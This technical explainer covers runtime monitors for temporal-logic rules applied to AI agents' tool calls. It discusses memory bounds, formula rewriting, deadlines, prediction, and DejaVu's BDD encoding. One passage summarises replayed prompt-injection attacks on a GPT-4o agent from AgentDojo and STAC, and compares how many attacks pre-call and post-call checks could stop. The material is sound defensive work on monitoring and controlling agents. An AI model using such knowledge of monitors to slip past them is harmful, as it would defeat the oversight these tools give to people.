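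Other rejected formulas are harmless because their results are always finite. No algorithm can recognize every such formula, so a test that accepts only these formulas has to reject some of them. One example is p(x) ∧ (q(x,y) S r(y)). When r(y) holds now, the "since" part is true for every x, but p(x) allows only finitely many. An automatic translation can turn this formula into one that the test accepts, but the output distinguishes three cases and contains additional temporal operators, each of which needs its own table.

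### The space theorem

Basin and colleagues measure the monitor's state by the total number of rows in the tables it stores. They measure the input by d, the number of distinct values in the events so far, including any constants in the rule. Their theorem has three conditions:

- All event tables are finite. The results of the rule, of its temporal parts and of the formulas directly under a temporal operator depend only on values that have appeared, so they are finite too.
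- Every future operator has a time limit.
- For some fixed number ℓ, at most ℓ consecutive time points have the same clock value. A time point is one position in the trace, here one event.

Under these conditions, the monitor stores fewer than s(d) rows after every event, where s is a polynomial that depends on the rule and on ℓ, but not on the length of the trace. The degree of s is the largest number of columns in any table.

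The degree comes from the number of possible rows. A row with k columns has one of d values in each column, so there are at most d^k different rows. Some tables also have columns for ages or positions in the trace, but the proof shows that these take only a fixed number of values and contribute a constant factor. The exponent is therefore the number of free variables in the largest temporal part or the number of arguments of an event, whichever is larger. The published proof takes its exponent from the events alone. This is too small for the order rule, because the rule's events have one argument each but the monitor has to store pairs. The theorem itself covers all tables, so it avoids this error.

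The clock condition matters only for rules about the future. Suppose a rule has two parts, one about what happens before the clock next advances and one about what happens up to a tick later. The monitor can evaluate the first part as soon as the clock advances, but it has to store the results until it can evaluate the second. If 10,000 events share a clock value, it stores 10,000 small tables, even if they all contain the same single value. With past-only rules such as the order rule, the monitor evaluates each event immediately, so no backlog can form.

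The theorem measures space in rows, so a 200-character path counts as much as a one-letter file name. It also gives no limit on the time per event.

### Rules that name points in time

A polynomial bound is much better than what is known for more expressive languages. Chomicki and Toman (1997) consider it an advantage of temporal logic that its operators hide references to time. Toman also studies a language strictly more expressive than first-order temporal logic, in which a rule can name and compare points in time, as in "there are times t₁ < t₂ such that …".

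Toman's method for it keeps a selection of complete past states. If two past times would play the same role in the rule no matter what happens later, the method keeps only one of them. The number of states it keeps does not depend on the length of the history, but it can be very large. Consider a database that records the set of open files at each step, and a rule that depends on whether the same set has occurred twice. The method has to keep one copy of every set that has occurred, because any of them could occur again. With 20 files, there are 2²⁰ possible sets, about a million. In general, the bound on the number of states is a tower of exponentials whose height can reach the number of nested quantifiers in the rule. Basin and colleagues therefore recommend their own logic whenever it can express the rule.

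Toman also shows that some simple rules have no bounded encoding. One such rule tests whether a has occurred more often than b, for example to prevent an agent from sending more messages than the user has approved. The monitor has to store the difference between two counts, which can grow without limit. Even after a million events, however, the difference fits into 21 bits, which may be less memory than a single file name needs. A bounded encoding can need far more, such as a million stored sets for 20 files.

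### From distinct values to rows

The d^k bound is a worst case, and many rules stay far below it. Suppose the approval rule had no 24-hour limit, so that approvals never expired. Each approval event contains one file and one recipient and adds at most one row, so n events would give at most n rows. After 2,000 approvals for 1,000 files and 1,000 recipients, the table would have at most 2,000 rows, while the theorem would allow about 4,000,000 because it does not distinguish files from recipients.

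The table can grow faster than the trace when the monitor combines values from different events. For example, a rule might require the agent to have read a file and looked up the recipient before attaching the file to a message.

∀f ∀r (attach(f,r) → ⊖(P read(f) ∧ P listed(r)))

The formula after ⊖ has two free variables whose values come from different events. After 1,000 reads of different files and 1,000 lookups of different recipients, it holds for all 1,000,000 pairs of file and recipient, so 2,000 events produce a million rows.

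Toman gives a similar example with k variables, P(p(x₁) ∧ … ∧ p(x_k)), to show how large a table can become. As printed, the formula adds at most one row per state, because each state in the example contains only one value. With another P before each p, the table has n^k rows after n events with different values, so the exponent in the space theorem cannot be lowered in general.

The order rule also combines events. Its table of pairs has 12,497,500 rows for 5,000 requests, or 200 MB, although storing the order of the requests requires only log₂(5,000!) bits, or 6.8 kB. The table reaches this size even if the agent answers every request before the next one arrives, because P never removes a row. The table therefore grows with the square of the number of requests that have ever arrived, while the lower bound for this rule grows with the number waiting at once.

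### What a large table costs at each event

Large tables take time as well as memory. When request number 5,000 arrives, the monitor has to insert the 4,999 new pairs that the join produces. The work for each new request therefore grows in proportion to the number of earlier requests, even though each event contains only one value.

The cost of an answer depends on how the monitor organizes the table. To check answer(y), it needs all pairs with that y. If the table is sorted by y, about 24 comparisons lead to the right place among 12.5 million rows. For the last request, the monitor then reads 4,999 pairs and looks up each x in the table of answered requests. If the table is sorted by x, or not at all, the monitor has to go through all 12.5 million rows. Suppose it examines ten million rows per second:

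| Method | Rows examined for the last of 5,000 answers | Time for that answer | Rows examined for all 5,000 answers | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the whole table | 12.5 million | 1.25 seconds | 62.5 billion | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Table sorted by y | 4,999 | 0.5 milliseconds | 12.5 million | 1.25 seconds |
| List in order of arrival | 1 | Negligible | 5,000 | Negligible |

The figures are for a session in which all requests arrive first and the agent then answers them in order. They exclude lookups among the answered requests, which add to the time both table methods take.

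A monitor can also waste time on events that have nothing to do with a rule. A literal implementation of the update for φ S ψ checks every stored row at every event, even if the event changes nothing. The attachment rule is worse. If the monitor recomputes the conjunction after ⊖ at every event, it builds a million pairs each time, which takes a tenth of a second at the same speed.

The standard remedy in databases is to store the result of a query and apply only the changes. Toman describes an implementation of Chomicki's method that does this using triggers, small programs that the database runs whenever its contents change. In their 2008 paper, Basin and colleagues left efficient data structures for updating the tables to future work. Basin, Krstić and colleagues describe several later improvements. VeriMon, a monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness, introduced a data structure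 that speeds up the evaluation of S, and StaticMon generates a separate C++ program for each rule, which is faster than MonPoly on many benchmarks. Such improvements reduce the work per row, but the number of rows still depends mostly on the formula.

### Rewriting a rule to shrink its tables

Two formulas with the same meaning can need tables of very different sizes. In the attachment rule, ⊖(P read(f) ∧ P listed(r)) means the same as ⊖P read(f) ∧ ⊖P listed(r), but in the second form each temporal part has only one free variable. With 1,000 files and 1,000 recipients, the monitor then stores 2,000 rows, one per file or recipient, instead of a million rows of file-recipient pairs.

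This solves only half of the problem. The negated rule is now attach(f,r) ∧ ¬(⊖P read(f) ∧ ⊖P listed(r)). A monitor that evaluates it from the inside out still joins the two small tables into a million pairs before it applies the negation. It no longer has to store the pairs between events, but it spends the time to build them. A further step avoids this:

(attach(f,r) ∧ ¬⊖P read(f)) ∨ (attach(f,r) ∧ ¬⊖P listed(r))

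Each half is an anti-join that starts from the one attachment in the current event. The monitor looks up the file in one table and the recipient in the other, and forms no other pair. The rewriting procedure of Basin and colleagues contains both rules needed for this step, but it is meant to make formulas acceptable to the monitor, and the speedup is a side effect.

Moving a quantifier inwards can also remove a column. The rule that some manager must have approved a shared file contains ∃m P approve(m,f). The monitor stores pairs of managers and files for this formula and deletes the manager's column only when it evaluates the rule. With the equivalent formula P ∃m approve(m,f), it deletes the column before storing anything. If 20 managers have each approved the same 1,000 files, the table shrinks from 20,000 rows to 1,000. The quantifier cannot always move inwards. If managers can revoke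 their own approvals, the condition becomes ∃m (¬revoke(m,f) S approve(m,f)), and m now occurs on both sides of S. The monitor needs the pairs because when one manager revokes an approval, another manager's approval of the same file may still stand.

The monitor can also leave out rows that the rest of the rule makes irrelevant. Suppose the recipient rule applies only to addresses outside the company, which the monitor recognizes by their domain. The monitor can then store P(listed(r) ∧ external(r)) instead of P listed(r). If 300 of 10,000 listed recipients are external, the table has 300 rows instead of 10,000.

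For the order rule, no such step removes a variable, but a different formula keeps the table small in ordinary sessions. A violation means that the agent answers y while an earlier request x is still waiting:

answer(y) ∧ (¬answer(x) S (request(y) ∧ ⊖(¬answer(x) S request(x))))

Given the rule's companion conditions, this formula finds the same violations as before, but both uses of S now delete the rows for x as soon as the agent answers x. If the agent follows the rule and at most ten requests wait at any time, the table never has more than 45 pairs, however many requests arrive over the session. If 5,000 requests wait at once, the table again has 12.5 million pairs.

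MonPoly simplifies formulas to some extent itself, but the tool paper by Basin and colleagues advises users to inspect the formula that the program will run, which a command-line option displays, and to simplify it by hand. For example, they replace ∃x (p(x,y) ∧ q(z)) with (∃x p(x,y)) ∧ q(z). If p has 100 values of x for each of ten values of y, and q has 1,000 values, the first form builds a million rows and then reduces them to 10,000. The second form reduces p to ten rows before the join, which then builds only the 10,000 rows of the result.

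## Rules that look only at the past

A monitor needs at most two versions of each set it computes, one for the current event and one for the previous, to check a rule that contains only past operators, such as the recipient, file, approval or order rule. It also reaches a final verdict on each event as soon as the event arrives.

### Current and previous sets

To compute the sets for a new event, the monitor needs only that event and the sets for the previous one, because no operator's definition refers directly to anything older. At event i, the sets for "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers depend only on other sets at event i. The set for ⊖φ is the set for φ at event i − 1, and the recursion for S combines current sets with its own result at event i − 1. Once the monitor has computed the sets for event i, it can therefore delete all earlier ones.

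DejaVu, by Havelund and colleagues, uses the same two arrays as the propositional monitor but stores sets in them instead of bits. When an event arrives, the current array becomes the previous one, and the program computes new entries, starting with the innermost parts of the formula. The rule for closing files, ∀f (close(f) → ⊖(¬close(f) S open(f))), needs both arrays because ⊖ refers to the previous event. In the example session, the agent opens the budget at event 6 and closes the report at event 7.

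| Part of the rule | Set at event 6 | Set at event 7 |
|---|---|---|
| open(f) | {budget} | empty |
| close(f) | empty | {report} |
| ¬close(f) S open(f) | {report, budget} | {budget} |
| ⊖(¬close(f) S open(f)) | {report} | {report, budget} |

At event 7, the report is no longer in the current set for S, but it is still in the previous one, so the agent was allowed to close it.

Rules can also refer to events further back. In ⊖⊖⊖φ, each ⊖ is a separate part of the formula, and its stored set is one event older than the set of the part inside it. The monitor still needs only two arrays, with three more entries in each. For a time window, as in the approval rule, it must also store ages, but it still computes the new table from the previous one.

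The two copies can still be large. The lower bounds for the recipient, file, approval and order rules apply here because all four rules look only at the past. The memory needed for such rules doesn't depend on the number of events, but it still depends on the number of distinct values.

### Checking a call before it runs

Because a past-only rule never depends on later events, a monitor can check a proposed tool call as if it were the next event. If the rule fails, the monitor blocks the call, discards the sets it has just computed and keeps the old ones. If it kept the new sets, the report would count as open after a blocked open(report), and the monitor would later allow a write to it.

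The result of the proposed call is not yet available at this point. In the rule language of Kamath and colleagues, the "Before" condition can therefore compare the arguments of the proposed call with the arguments and outputs of earlier calls, but not with later outputs. The event listed(ana) can enter the trace only after the lookup returns. Likewise, before a file is read, a monitor cannot apply a rule against reading files that contain passwords unless it already has information about the file's contents. After the read, it could still withhold the result from the model.

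A monitor can stop more attacks if it checks each call before the call runs. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 1,931 successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from the AgentDojo benchmark. Their rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When the rules fired early, the median lead was one tool call. A monitor that checks calls after they run could have stopped at most 52.4% of these attacks, while one that checks them in advance could have stopped up to 70.1%. For the attack chains in the STAC benchmark, the limits are 11.8% and 73.3%. These are upper limits because the runs were recordings, and a live agent might have tried another route after a blocked call.

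### Waiting for a deadline

Some natural rules concern the future. Suppose an agent creates temporary accounts and must delete each one within an hour:

∀a (create(a) → F[0,1h] delete(a))

F stands for "now or at some later time". When the agent creates an account, nobody can yet know whether this rule holds. For such rules, Basin and colleagues delay the verdict on each event until the time limit has passed. Their example is a rule that every input value must appear as an output less than six time units later. The following table uses their trace.

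| Time | Input | Output | Verdict for this event | When the monitor can give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | holds | at time 7 |
| 1 | 2 | none | holds | at time 7 |
| 3 | none | 2 | holds | at time 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | violated | at time 13 |
| 7 | none | none | holds | at time 13 |
| 9 | 4 | none | holds | at time 15 or later |
| 13 | none | 4 | holds | at time 19 or later |

Value 2 appears as an output at time 3, which decides the verdict for the second event, but the monitor still waits until time 7 to report it. It even delays the verdict for events without an input, even though the rule does not apply to them. The violation at time 6 is certain from time 12, but the next event does not arrive until time 13.

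While it waits, the monitor has to buffer data from the events inside the time limit. If an agent produces 20 events a minute and the limit is one hour, about 1,200 events are waiting for a verdict at any moment. Nested limits add up, so if someone must also confirm each deletion within two hours, the monitor may have to wait three hours.

The delay also affects past-only rules that share a formula with a deadline. If a user joins the recipient rule and the account rule with "and", the monitor evaluates the combined formula only after an hour, so the alarm about a forbidden mail comes an hour late. Monitoring the two rules separately avoids this delay.

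### How many obligations stay open

A monitor can store open obligations instead of buffering events. EnfGuard, the tool that Hublet, Lima and colleagues present in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, keeps a set of future obligations, each with its own values and remaining time. For the account rule, each new account adds an obligation that lasts until the agent deletes the account or the hour is over.

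The average number of open obligations is their creation rate multiplied by the average time each stays open. For an agent that creates two accounts a minute, the table compares the one-hour rule with the rule that the agent must eventually delete each account, ∀a (create(a) → F delete(a)).

| What the agent does | Open obligations with the one-hour limit | Open obligations without a limit, after eight hours |
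|---|---|---|
| Deletes every account after 10 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| Deletes 95% after 10 minutes and forgets the rest | 25 | 67 |
| Deletes no accounts | 120 | 960 |

At this rate, the time limit keeps the number of open obligations at or below 120. Without it, each account the agent forgets to delete leaves an obligation that may stay open for the rest of the session, and the monitor can never report a violation because the agent could still delete the account later. MonPoly, a tool by Basin and colleagues, rejects future operators that have no time limit.

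The accounts with open obligations are exactly those in the set for the past formula ¬delete(a) S create(a). A user who wants no accounts left over can therefore require this set to be empty when the session ends, provided that the trace contains an event for the end:

∀a (end → ¬(¬delete(a) S create(a)))

The monitor stores the same accounts as before, but now it can give a verdict.

Other rules phrased about the future restrict a later action, so a monitor can check them by looking at the past when that action is attempted. For example, only a use can violate the rule "After creating an account, the agent does not use it until the user approves it." The past version is ∀a (use(a) → ¬(¬approve(a) S create(a))). It finds the same violations, and a monitor can block the forbidden use before it happens.

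### A deadline as a past rule

A deadline is violated when something does not happen in time, so there is no forbidden call to block. A past rule can still detect the violation afterwards. The general technique, called pastification, turns future operators into past ones and delays the verdict, as *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) explains.

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, give an exact version for signals, which are quantities, such as temperature, that have a value at every moment. One of their formulas requires a signal to settle within 10 time units and then remain steady for 8. To evaluate it at time t, a monitor may need values up to t + 18. They replace t with t − 18 in the formula, which puts all these values in the past, and prove that the new formula holds at t + 18 exactly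 when the old one holds at t. The monitor can evaluate the new formula without waiting, but it has to store the last 18 time units of the signal.

An event trace has no entry at most moments, so the same shift does not work directly: there may be no event exactly one hour after an account was created. The account rule can instead forbid accounts that are too old:

∀a ¬(¬delete(a) S(1h,∞) create(a))

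The interval (1h,∞) means that the creation happened more than an hour ago. The formula is false if the agent created some account more than an hour ago and has not deleted it since. Suppose the agent creates an account at 09:00 and does not delete it, and the next events arrive at 09:40 and 10:20. The alarm comes at 10:20, twenty minutes after the deadline. If no event arrives after 09:40, the alarm never comes. A monitor for the original future rule has the same problem, because it also needs an event to detect that the hour has passed.

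Unlike the future rule, the past rule misses the violation if the event at 10:20 is the late deletion itself, because ¬delete(a) is false at that event. A second rule catches this case by requiring every deletion to come within an hour of the creation: ∀a (delete(a) → P[0,1h] create(a)). This works if the agent deletes only temporary accounts that it created during the session and never reuses a name.

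The two forms also need different amounts of memory when the agent breaks the rule. The future version can discard an account once it has reported the violation. The past version keeps every overdue account and reports the violation again at each event until the agent deletes the account. If the agent deletes nothing, the past version stores 960 accounts after eight hours, while the future version stores 120 open obligations.

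The monitor needs clock events to raise an alarm in a quiet session. Hublet and colleagues run their tool at every clock tick, even if the system has done nothing. With one tick a minute, the alarm is at most a minute late. Eight hours of ticks add 480 events but no new values, so the stored sets do not grow. However, ticks change the meaning of ⊖. The rule ∀f (write(f) → ⊖open(f)) requires the agent to open a file immediately before writing it. If a tick falls between the two events, the monitor raises a false alarm, so rules like this one need a trace without ticks.

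Even an alarm raised as soon as the deadline passes is too late to prevent the violation. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that an enforcement mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, and it can only observe the passage of time. One remedy is to add a past rule that gives a warning after 50 minutes, which leaves ten minutes to delete the account. EnfGuard can also delete the account itself just before the deadline, if it has permission.

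When Basin and colleagues published their algorithm in 2008, it was an open question whether every rule with time-limited future operators has an equivalent past-only rule. They also did not know whether the past-only versions could be equally short. Without variables, every rule whose violations show up after finitely many events can be written as "always φ", where φ looks only at the past. With variables, some such rules cannot be written this way, even if φ may also contain time-limited future operators.

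### Early verdicts and prediction

A violation can become certain long before a monitor reports it. Suppose an agent must delete temporary accounts within an hour but must never delete a locked account. It creates a temporary account at 09:00, and the user permanently locks it at 09:05. The agent will now break one of the two rules, but the monitor may not raise an alarm until 10:00. In *General Anticipatory Monitoring for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez use "anticipation" to mean giving a verdict as soon as it becomes inevitable.

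Algorithms can do this for rules without variables, but Bauer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do it for all first-order rules. In *Runtime Verification Prediction for Traces with Data*, Omer and Peled (2023) prove that this is impossible even for all rules of the form "always φ" with φ past-only. They also use the Post correspondence problem, but their rule needs no outside program to test values. Instead, the trace contains a proposed solution, one letter at a time. After each letter, two more events name the left string and the right string it belongs to, and each use of a string gets a new name. A past-only formula φ checks at the end whether the letters form a solution. Some continuation makes φ true exactly when the instance has a solution. A monitor for "always ¬φ" that reported as soon as a violation was impossible would therefore solve the Post correspondence problem.

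Omer and Peled instead compute which verdicts are possible within the next k events, where the user chooses k. Trying every continuation is impractical because n possible events at each step give nᵏ sequences, and n grows with the number of values. Their method treats two values as interchangeable if swapping them leaves every stored set unchanged, and tries only one value from each group of interchangeable values.

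The file rule has at most three groups: the file in the latest event, the other open files, and all remaining names, including those that have never appeared. With three kinds of event (open, close and write), this gives at most nine cases per step and at most 6,561 sequences of four events. After 1,000 different files, trying every known name and one new name instead would take about 8 × 10¹³ sequences. The order rule benefits much less because each request has a different place in the stored order, so no two requests that have arrived are interchangeable.

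Omer and Peled added the method to DejaVu. For one rule and a trace of at most 150 events, predicting four events ahead took 0.05 seconds, while trying every continuation took 131.54 seconds. In other cases, trying every continuation did not finish within 1,000 seconds. Prediction is far slower than ordinary monitoring, which typically takes microseconds per event. Looking four events ahead can take a significant fraction of a second, so Omer and Peled expect prediction to keep up with only a few events per second. They recommend running it as a separate task so that it does not delay the ordinary verdicts. That speed is enough for an agent that makes one tool call every few seconds.

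For many agent rules, though, the prediction is not very informative. An agent can always propose mail to an unlisted recipient, so the next event could always violate the recipient rule. Omer and Peled suggest combining their method with a model of what the monitored system can do next, which would exclude some continuations. Prediction is more useful when a violation takes several events to develop. If the agent has to delete each account within ten events instead of an hour, then once at most k events remain before a violation, a search of all continuations shows that the locked account will lead to one whatever the agent does.

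## Storing sets of values as binary decision diagrams in DejaVu

A monitor for past-only rules keeps at most two versions of each set, but a single set can be very large. For the order rule, 5,000 requests produce about 12.5 million pairs, and a table needs one row for each. DejaVu stores these sets as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are graphs whose size depends more on how regular the set is than on how many members it has.

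### From a decision tree to a BDD

A decision tree can test whether a given string belongs to a set of three-bit strings. The root tests the first bit, b₀, and has one edge for 0 and one for 1. The nodes on the second level test b₁ in the same way, and those on the third level test b₂. Each path ends in a leaf, which is 1 if the string belongs to the set and 0 if it does not. This tree has seven inner nodes and eight leaves, whatever the set.

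Two simplifications turn the tree into a BDD. A program repeats them until neither applies:

- If both edges of a node lead to the same place, the test makes no difference. The program removes the node and redirects the edges that led to it.
- If two nodes test the same bit and their edges lead to the same places, the program merges them. It also merges all leaves with the same value.

In the tree for the set {000, 010}, the two b₂ nodes below 00 and 01 behave identically, so they merge. The two below 10 and 11 lead to the leaf 0 either way, so they disappear. Now both edges of each b₁ node lead to the same place, so these nodes disappear too. The two remaining nodes, one for b₀ and one for b₂, represent the formula ¬b₀ ∧ ¬b₂. Havelund and Peled (2020) note in *BDDs for Representing Data in Runtime Verification* that this reduction takes linear time if the program sorts the nodes by the bit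 they test and by where their edges lead, which puts identical nodes next to each other.

If all paths test the bits in the same order, each set has exactly one fully simplified BDD. The empty set, for example, is always the single leaf 0. To intersect two sets, a program goes through both graphs in parallel, without listing the sets' members. It visits each pair of nodes at most once, so the time is at most proportional to the product of the two graph sizes.

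### Numbering the values

DejaVu gives each new value, such as a file name, the next unused bit string, called its enumeration, and builds BDDs from these strings rather than from the value's characters. In an example by Havelund and colleagues, the values "ab", "de", "af" and "fg" appear in this order and receive the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. A hash table maps each value to its string, so a value that appears again keeps the same string. DejaVu stores the set {de, af} as the BDD for {01, 10}. For a set of pairs, it joins the strings of the two values in each pair into one longer string.

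DejaVu uses 20 bits per variable by default, according to its documentation (Caltech, *DejaVu*, 2020). That is enough for about a million values. An agent that opened a new file every second would take twelve days to use them up.

The bit strings record only the order in which values first appeared. A monitor can check whether x and y are equal by comparing their bits, but it cannot tell from the strings for 650 and 700 which number is larger. In 2017, Havelund and colleagues had no efficient way to compare values by size. The 2020 version of DejaVu accepts such comparisons, for example in a rule that each bid in an auction must exceed the previous ones.

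### The algorithm on three events

In DejaVu's arrays for the current and the previous event, called *now* and *pre*, each entry is a BDD, which starts as the leaf 0. At each event, the monitor computes the new entries as follows:

| Part of the rule | New entry in *now* |
|---|---|
| open(f) | The BDD for the string of the opened file, or 0 if the event is not an "open" |
| φ ∧ ψ | now(φ) ∧ now(ψ) |
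| ¬φ | now(φ) with the leaves 0 and 1 exchanged |
| φ S ψ | now(ψ) ∨ (now(φ) ∧ pre(φ S ψ)) |
| ⊖φ | pre(φ) |
| ∃x φ | now(φ) after removing every bit of x |

To remove a bit, the monitor sets it to 0 in one copy of the BDD and to 1 in another, and joins the two copies with "or". The result no longer depends on the bit.

Havelund and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with the rule that a file may be closed only if someone opened it earlier in some mode m, such as "read" or "write":

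∀f (close(f) → ∃m P open(f,m))

The table below uses their three events and three bits per variable. DejaVu numbers files and modes separately, so "input" and "read" both get 000.

| Part of the rule | open(input, read) | open(output, write) | close(out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| open(f,m) | {(000, 000)} | {(001, 001)} | empty |
| P open(f,m) | {(000, 000)} | {(000, 000), (001, 001)} | {(000, 000), (001, 001)} |
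| ∃m P open(f,m) | {000} | {000, 001} | {000, 001} |
| close(f) | empty | empty | {010} |
| close(f) → ∃m P open(f,m) | all strings | all strings | all strings except 010 |
| The whole rule | true | true | false |

After the first event, the BDD for P open(f,m) has six nodes, because all six bits must be 0. After the second event, it has nine. Removing the bits of m leaves the set {000, 001}, which needs only two nodes because the last bit makes no difference. At the third event, the hash table has no entry for "out", so the monitor assigns it the string 010. The implication is false for this string, so the monitor reports a violation.

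### Values that have not appeared yet

Complementing a set exchanges the two leaves of its BDD, which does not change the number of nodes. The complement must also be correct for values the monitor has never seen. DejaVu ensures this with the bit strings it has not yet assigned to a value. The BDD for an event excludes all of these strings, and the logical operations treat them all alike, so each of them correctly represents any unseen value. When a new file appears and is assigned one of these strings, ¬P open(f) already holds for it.

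DejaVu can therefore accept rules that MonPoly rejects, such as ∀f ∀m (share(f) → P approve(m,f)). It evaluates this formula literally and reports a violation at every share. One version of MonPoly had no restriction on negation and represented infinite sets by regular expressions.

At least one string must always remain unused. Suppose the monitor has two bits per variable, and the values assigned to 00, 01, 10 and 11 have all occurred in g(x) events. The BDD for P g(x) is then the leaf 1, and its complement is the leaf 0. The monitor therefore evaluates ∃x ¬P g(x) as false, although infinitely many values have never occurred with g. To prevent this error, Havelund and colleagues reserve the string 11…1 for all unseen values. The error would not affect the recipient rule, because that rule can fail only for a recipient that the agent is mailing at that moment.

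Sometimes a user wants to quantify only over values that have appeared. For "some known address has never been listed", the 2017 paper gives the formula ∃r (seen(r) ∧ ¬P listed(r)), where seen(r) is a BDD for all strings assigned so far. The 2020 version applies this restriction automatically when a user writes "exists" or "forall", while "Exists" and "Forall" range over all possible values.

When a variable has a fixed set of values, the monitor must instead exclude bit strings that represent no value. For example, if files have only three modes and the monitor encodes them in two bits, the string 11 represents no mode. This string would keep ∃m ¬P used(m) true even after all three modes had been used, so the monitor adds the condition ¬(m₀ ∧ m₁) under the quantifier to exclude 11.

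One reserved string for all unseen values is not enough if a rule compares variables with each other. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, gives the example "if x = y, then p(x,y)". This is true if x and y are different unseen values and false if they are the same one, but a single string cannot distinguish the two cases. The paper's own monitor, WhyMon, excludes equality between variables. It uses a generalization of BDDs in which each node divides a variable's possible values into finitely many groups instead of testing a bit, so it cannot run out of bit strings.

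### Adding a bit

If a session needs more strings than expected, the monitor can add a bit to a variable. Let B be a BDD in which y has the bits y₀, y₁ and y₂. With a new leading bit y_new, Havelund and colleagues replace B with

(B ∧ ¬y_new) ∨ (B[y₀=1, y₁=1, y₂=1] ∧ y_new)

The expression in square brackets means that the monitor sets all three old bits to 1. If the new bit is 0, the string belongs to the same value as before, so the answer doesn't change. If the new bit is 1, the string has no value yet, so it gets the answer previously stored under 111 for unseen values.

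For example, suppose "report", "budget" and "notes" have the strings 00, 01 and 10, and the agent has opened the report and the notes. The set of unopened files is then {01, 11}, where 11 stands for all unseen names. With a third bit, the set becomes {001, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111}. The next new file can take 011, and 111 becomes the reserved string. For a set with one variable, the new bit adds at most one node.

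When the 2020 program runs out of strings, it instead stops with an error message such as "10 bits is not enough to represent variable i", and the user has to start again with more bits.

### How large a BDD can become

For one variable with n values, the monitor needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ bits, and the number of nodes in the BDD is at most proportional to n. For several variables, Havelund and colleagues give a limit proportional to the product of the number of values each variable has. With 1,000 files and 1,000 recipients, the limit is proportional to the million possible pairs, as is the size of a table listing them all.

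Many sets stay far below the limit. The following node counts are for the smallest sufficient number of bits.

| Set | Members | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 known recipients, after lookups have listed each of them | 10,000 | 10 |
| Any selection from 16,384 addresses | Up to 16,384 | At most 2,301 |
| All pairs of 1,000 read files and 1,000 listed recipients | 1,000,000 | 14 |
| Any selection from the pairs of 1,024 files and 1,024 recipients | Up to 1,048,576 | At most 131,069 |

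The first set is small because DejaVu numbers the values consecutively. The recipients so far are all the bit strings below 10,000, and a BDD can check whether a string is in that range with at most one node per bit. The set of a million pairs comes from the attachment rule, which doesn't need rewriting here. The BDD checks the conditions on the file and the recipient one after the other, so their node counts add up instead of multiplying.

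Irregular sets benefit much less from being stored as BDDs. If a user approves 2,000 random file-recipient pairs, drawn from 1,000 files and 1,000 recipients, the BDD has roughly 4,000 nodes, about twice the number of rows in a table of the same pairs.

Unneeded bits usually add little memory. If 14 bits are enough but the monitor uses 20, the six leading bits of every assigned string are 0, so the diagram for a set of recipients needs only six more nodes, one for each of these bits.

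### Why the order of the bits matters

The order rule needs the pairs in which x arrived before y. If the monitor numbers the requests as they arrive, these are the pairs in which x's bit string is smaller than y's. The size of the BDD depends heavily on the order in which it tests the bits.

Havelund and colleagues describe a layout that puts all bits of one variable before those of the other. If the bits of y come first, a graph comparing x and y needs a separate branch for every value of y, because each value allows a different set of values for x. If the bits alternate (y₀, x₀, y₁, x₁ and so on), the first position where the bit strings differ decides the comparison, and three nodes per position are enough.

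| Bits per variable | Pairs with x before y | Nodes, all bits of y first | Nodes, alternating bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 523,776 | 3,059 | 29 |
| 13 | 33,550,336 | 24,560 | 38 |

These numbers are for the comparison when every string belongs to a request. With alternating bits, excluding unused strings adds only a few nodes per bit. Even the worse order needs only 24,560 nodes, whereas a table would need more than 33 million rows.

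Alternating bits can also make a BDD larger. Suppose a rule needs all pairs of a confidential file and an external recipient, and the confidential files and external recipients are spread irregularly over the numbering. If all bits of the file come first, the size of the BDD is the sum of the sizes for the two sets. With alternating bits, the graph has to represent partial results for both conditions at once, so its size can approach the product of the two sizes.

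Unneeded bits also add more nodes in a set like "x arrived before y". When the bits of x and y are in separate blocks, each unneeded bit adds about one node per request. For 5,000 requests, 13 bits per variable are enough, so using 20 adds about 35,000 nodes and using 40 adds about 135,000. The order of the blocks also affects the time per event. A new request adds one branch if the bits of y come first, but if the bits of x come first, it belongs in the branch of every earlier request, and the monitor has to rebuild thousands of branches.

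### The table of strings

Any exact monitor for the order rule needs about 12 kB to store the order of 8,191 waiting requests, so a BDD of about a hundred nodes cannot be the whole evaluation state. The hash table holds the rest, because it stores each request with its number, and the numbers normally follow the order of arrival. If they don't, for example because an earlier overview listed all the requests in a different order, the BDD has to store the order of arrival itself and becomes much larger.

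A BDD compresses the sets but not this table. For 10,000 files with paths of 100 characters, the table takes at least 1 MB, while the BDD for the set of all these files has fewer than 20 nodes. The table also keeps values that no longer matter. If an agent opens and closes 5,000 files one after another, the set for the file rule never has more than one member, but the table grows to 5,000 entries. In its basic form, DejaVu's memory therefore grows with the number of distinct values, even for rules that need only bounded memory in such a session. *BDDs on the run* describes a later method that discards values once they can no longer affect a verdict.

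### The 2017 benchmark against MonPoly

Havelund and colleagues compared DejaVu with MonPoly on three properties:

- ACCESS: a user accesses a file only while the user is logged in and the file is open.
- FILE: a file may be closed only if it is open in some mode.
- FIFO: items leave a queue in the order in which they entered. This is the order rule with its three companion conditions.

Each log first accumulates data and then uses a small part of it. In the tool's documentation, a log that matches the longest one for ACCESS has 1,100,006 events, of which 500,000 are logins, 520,001 open a file, and only 20,002 are accesses. Such logs test how well a monitor handles a large evaluation state, but they do not resemble a session in which an agent closes its files as it goes.

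The following results are for DejaVu with 20 bits per variable. The times per event are the total times divided by the number of events.

| Property | Events | MonPoly, total | MonPoly, per event | DejaVu, total | DejaVu, per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | 11,006 | 1.9 s | 0.17 ms | 3.1 s | 0.28 ms |
| ACCESS | 110,006 | 241.9 s | 2.2 ms | 6.1 s | 0.055 ms |
| ACCESS | 1,100,006 | 58,455.8 s | 53 ms | 36.8 s | 0.033 ms |
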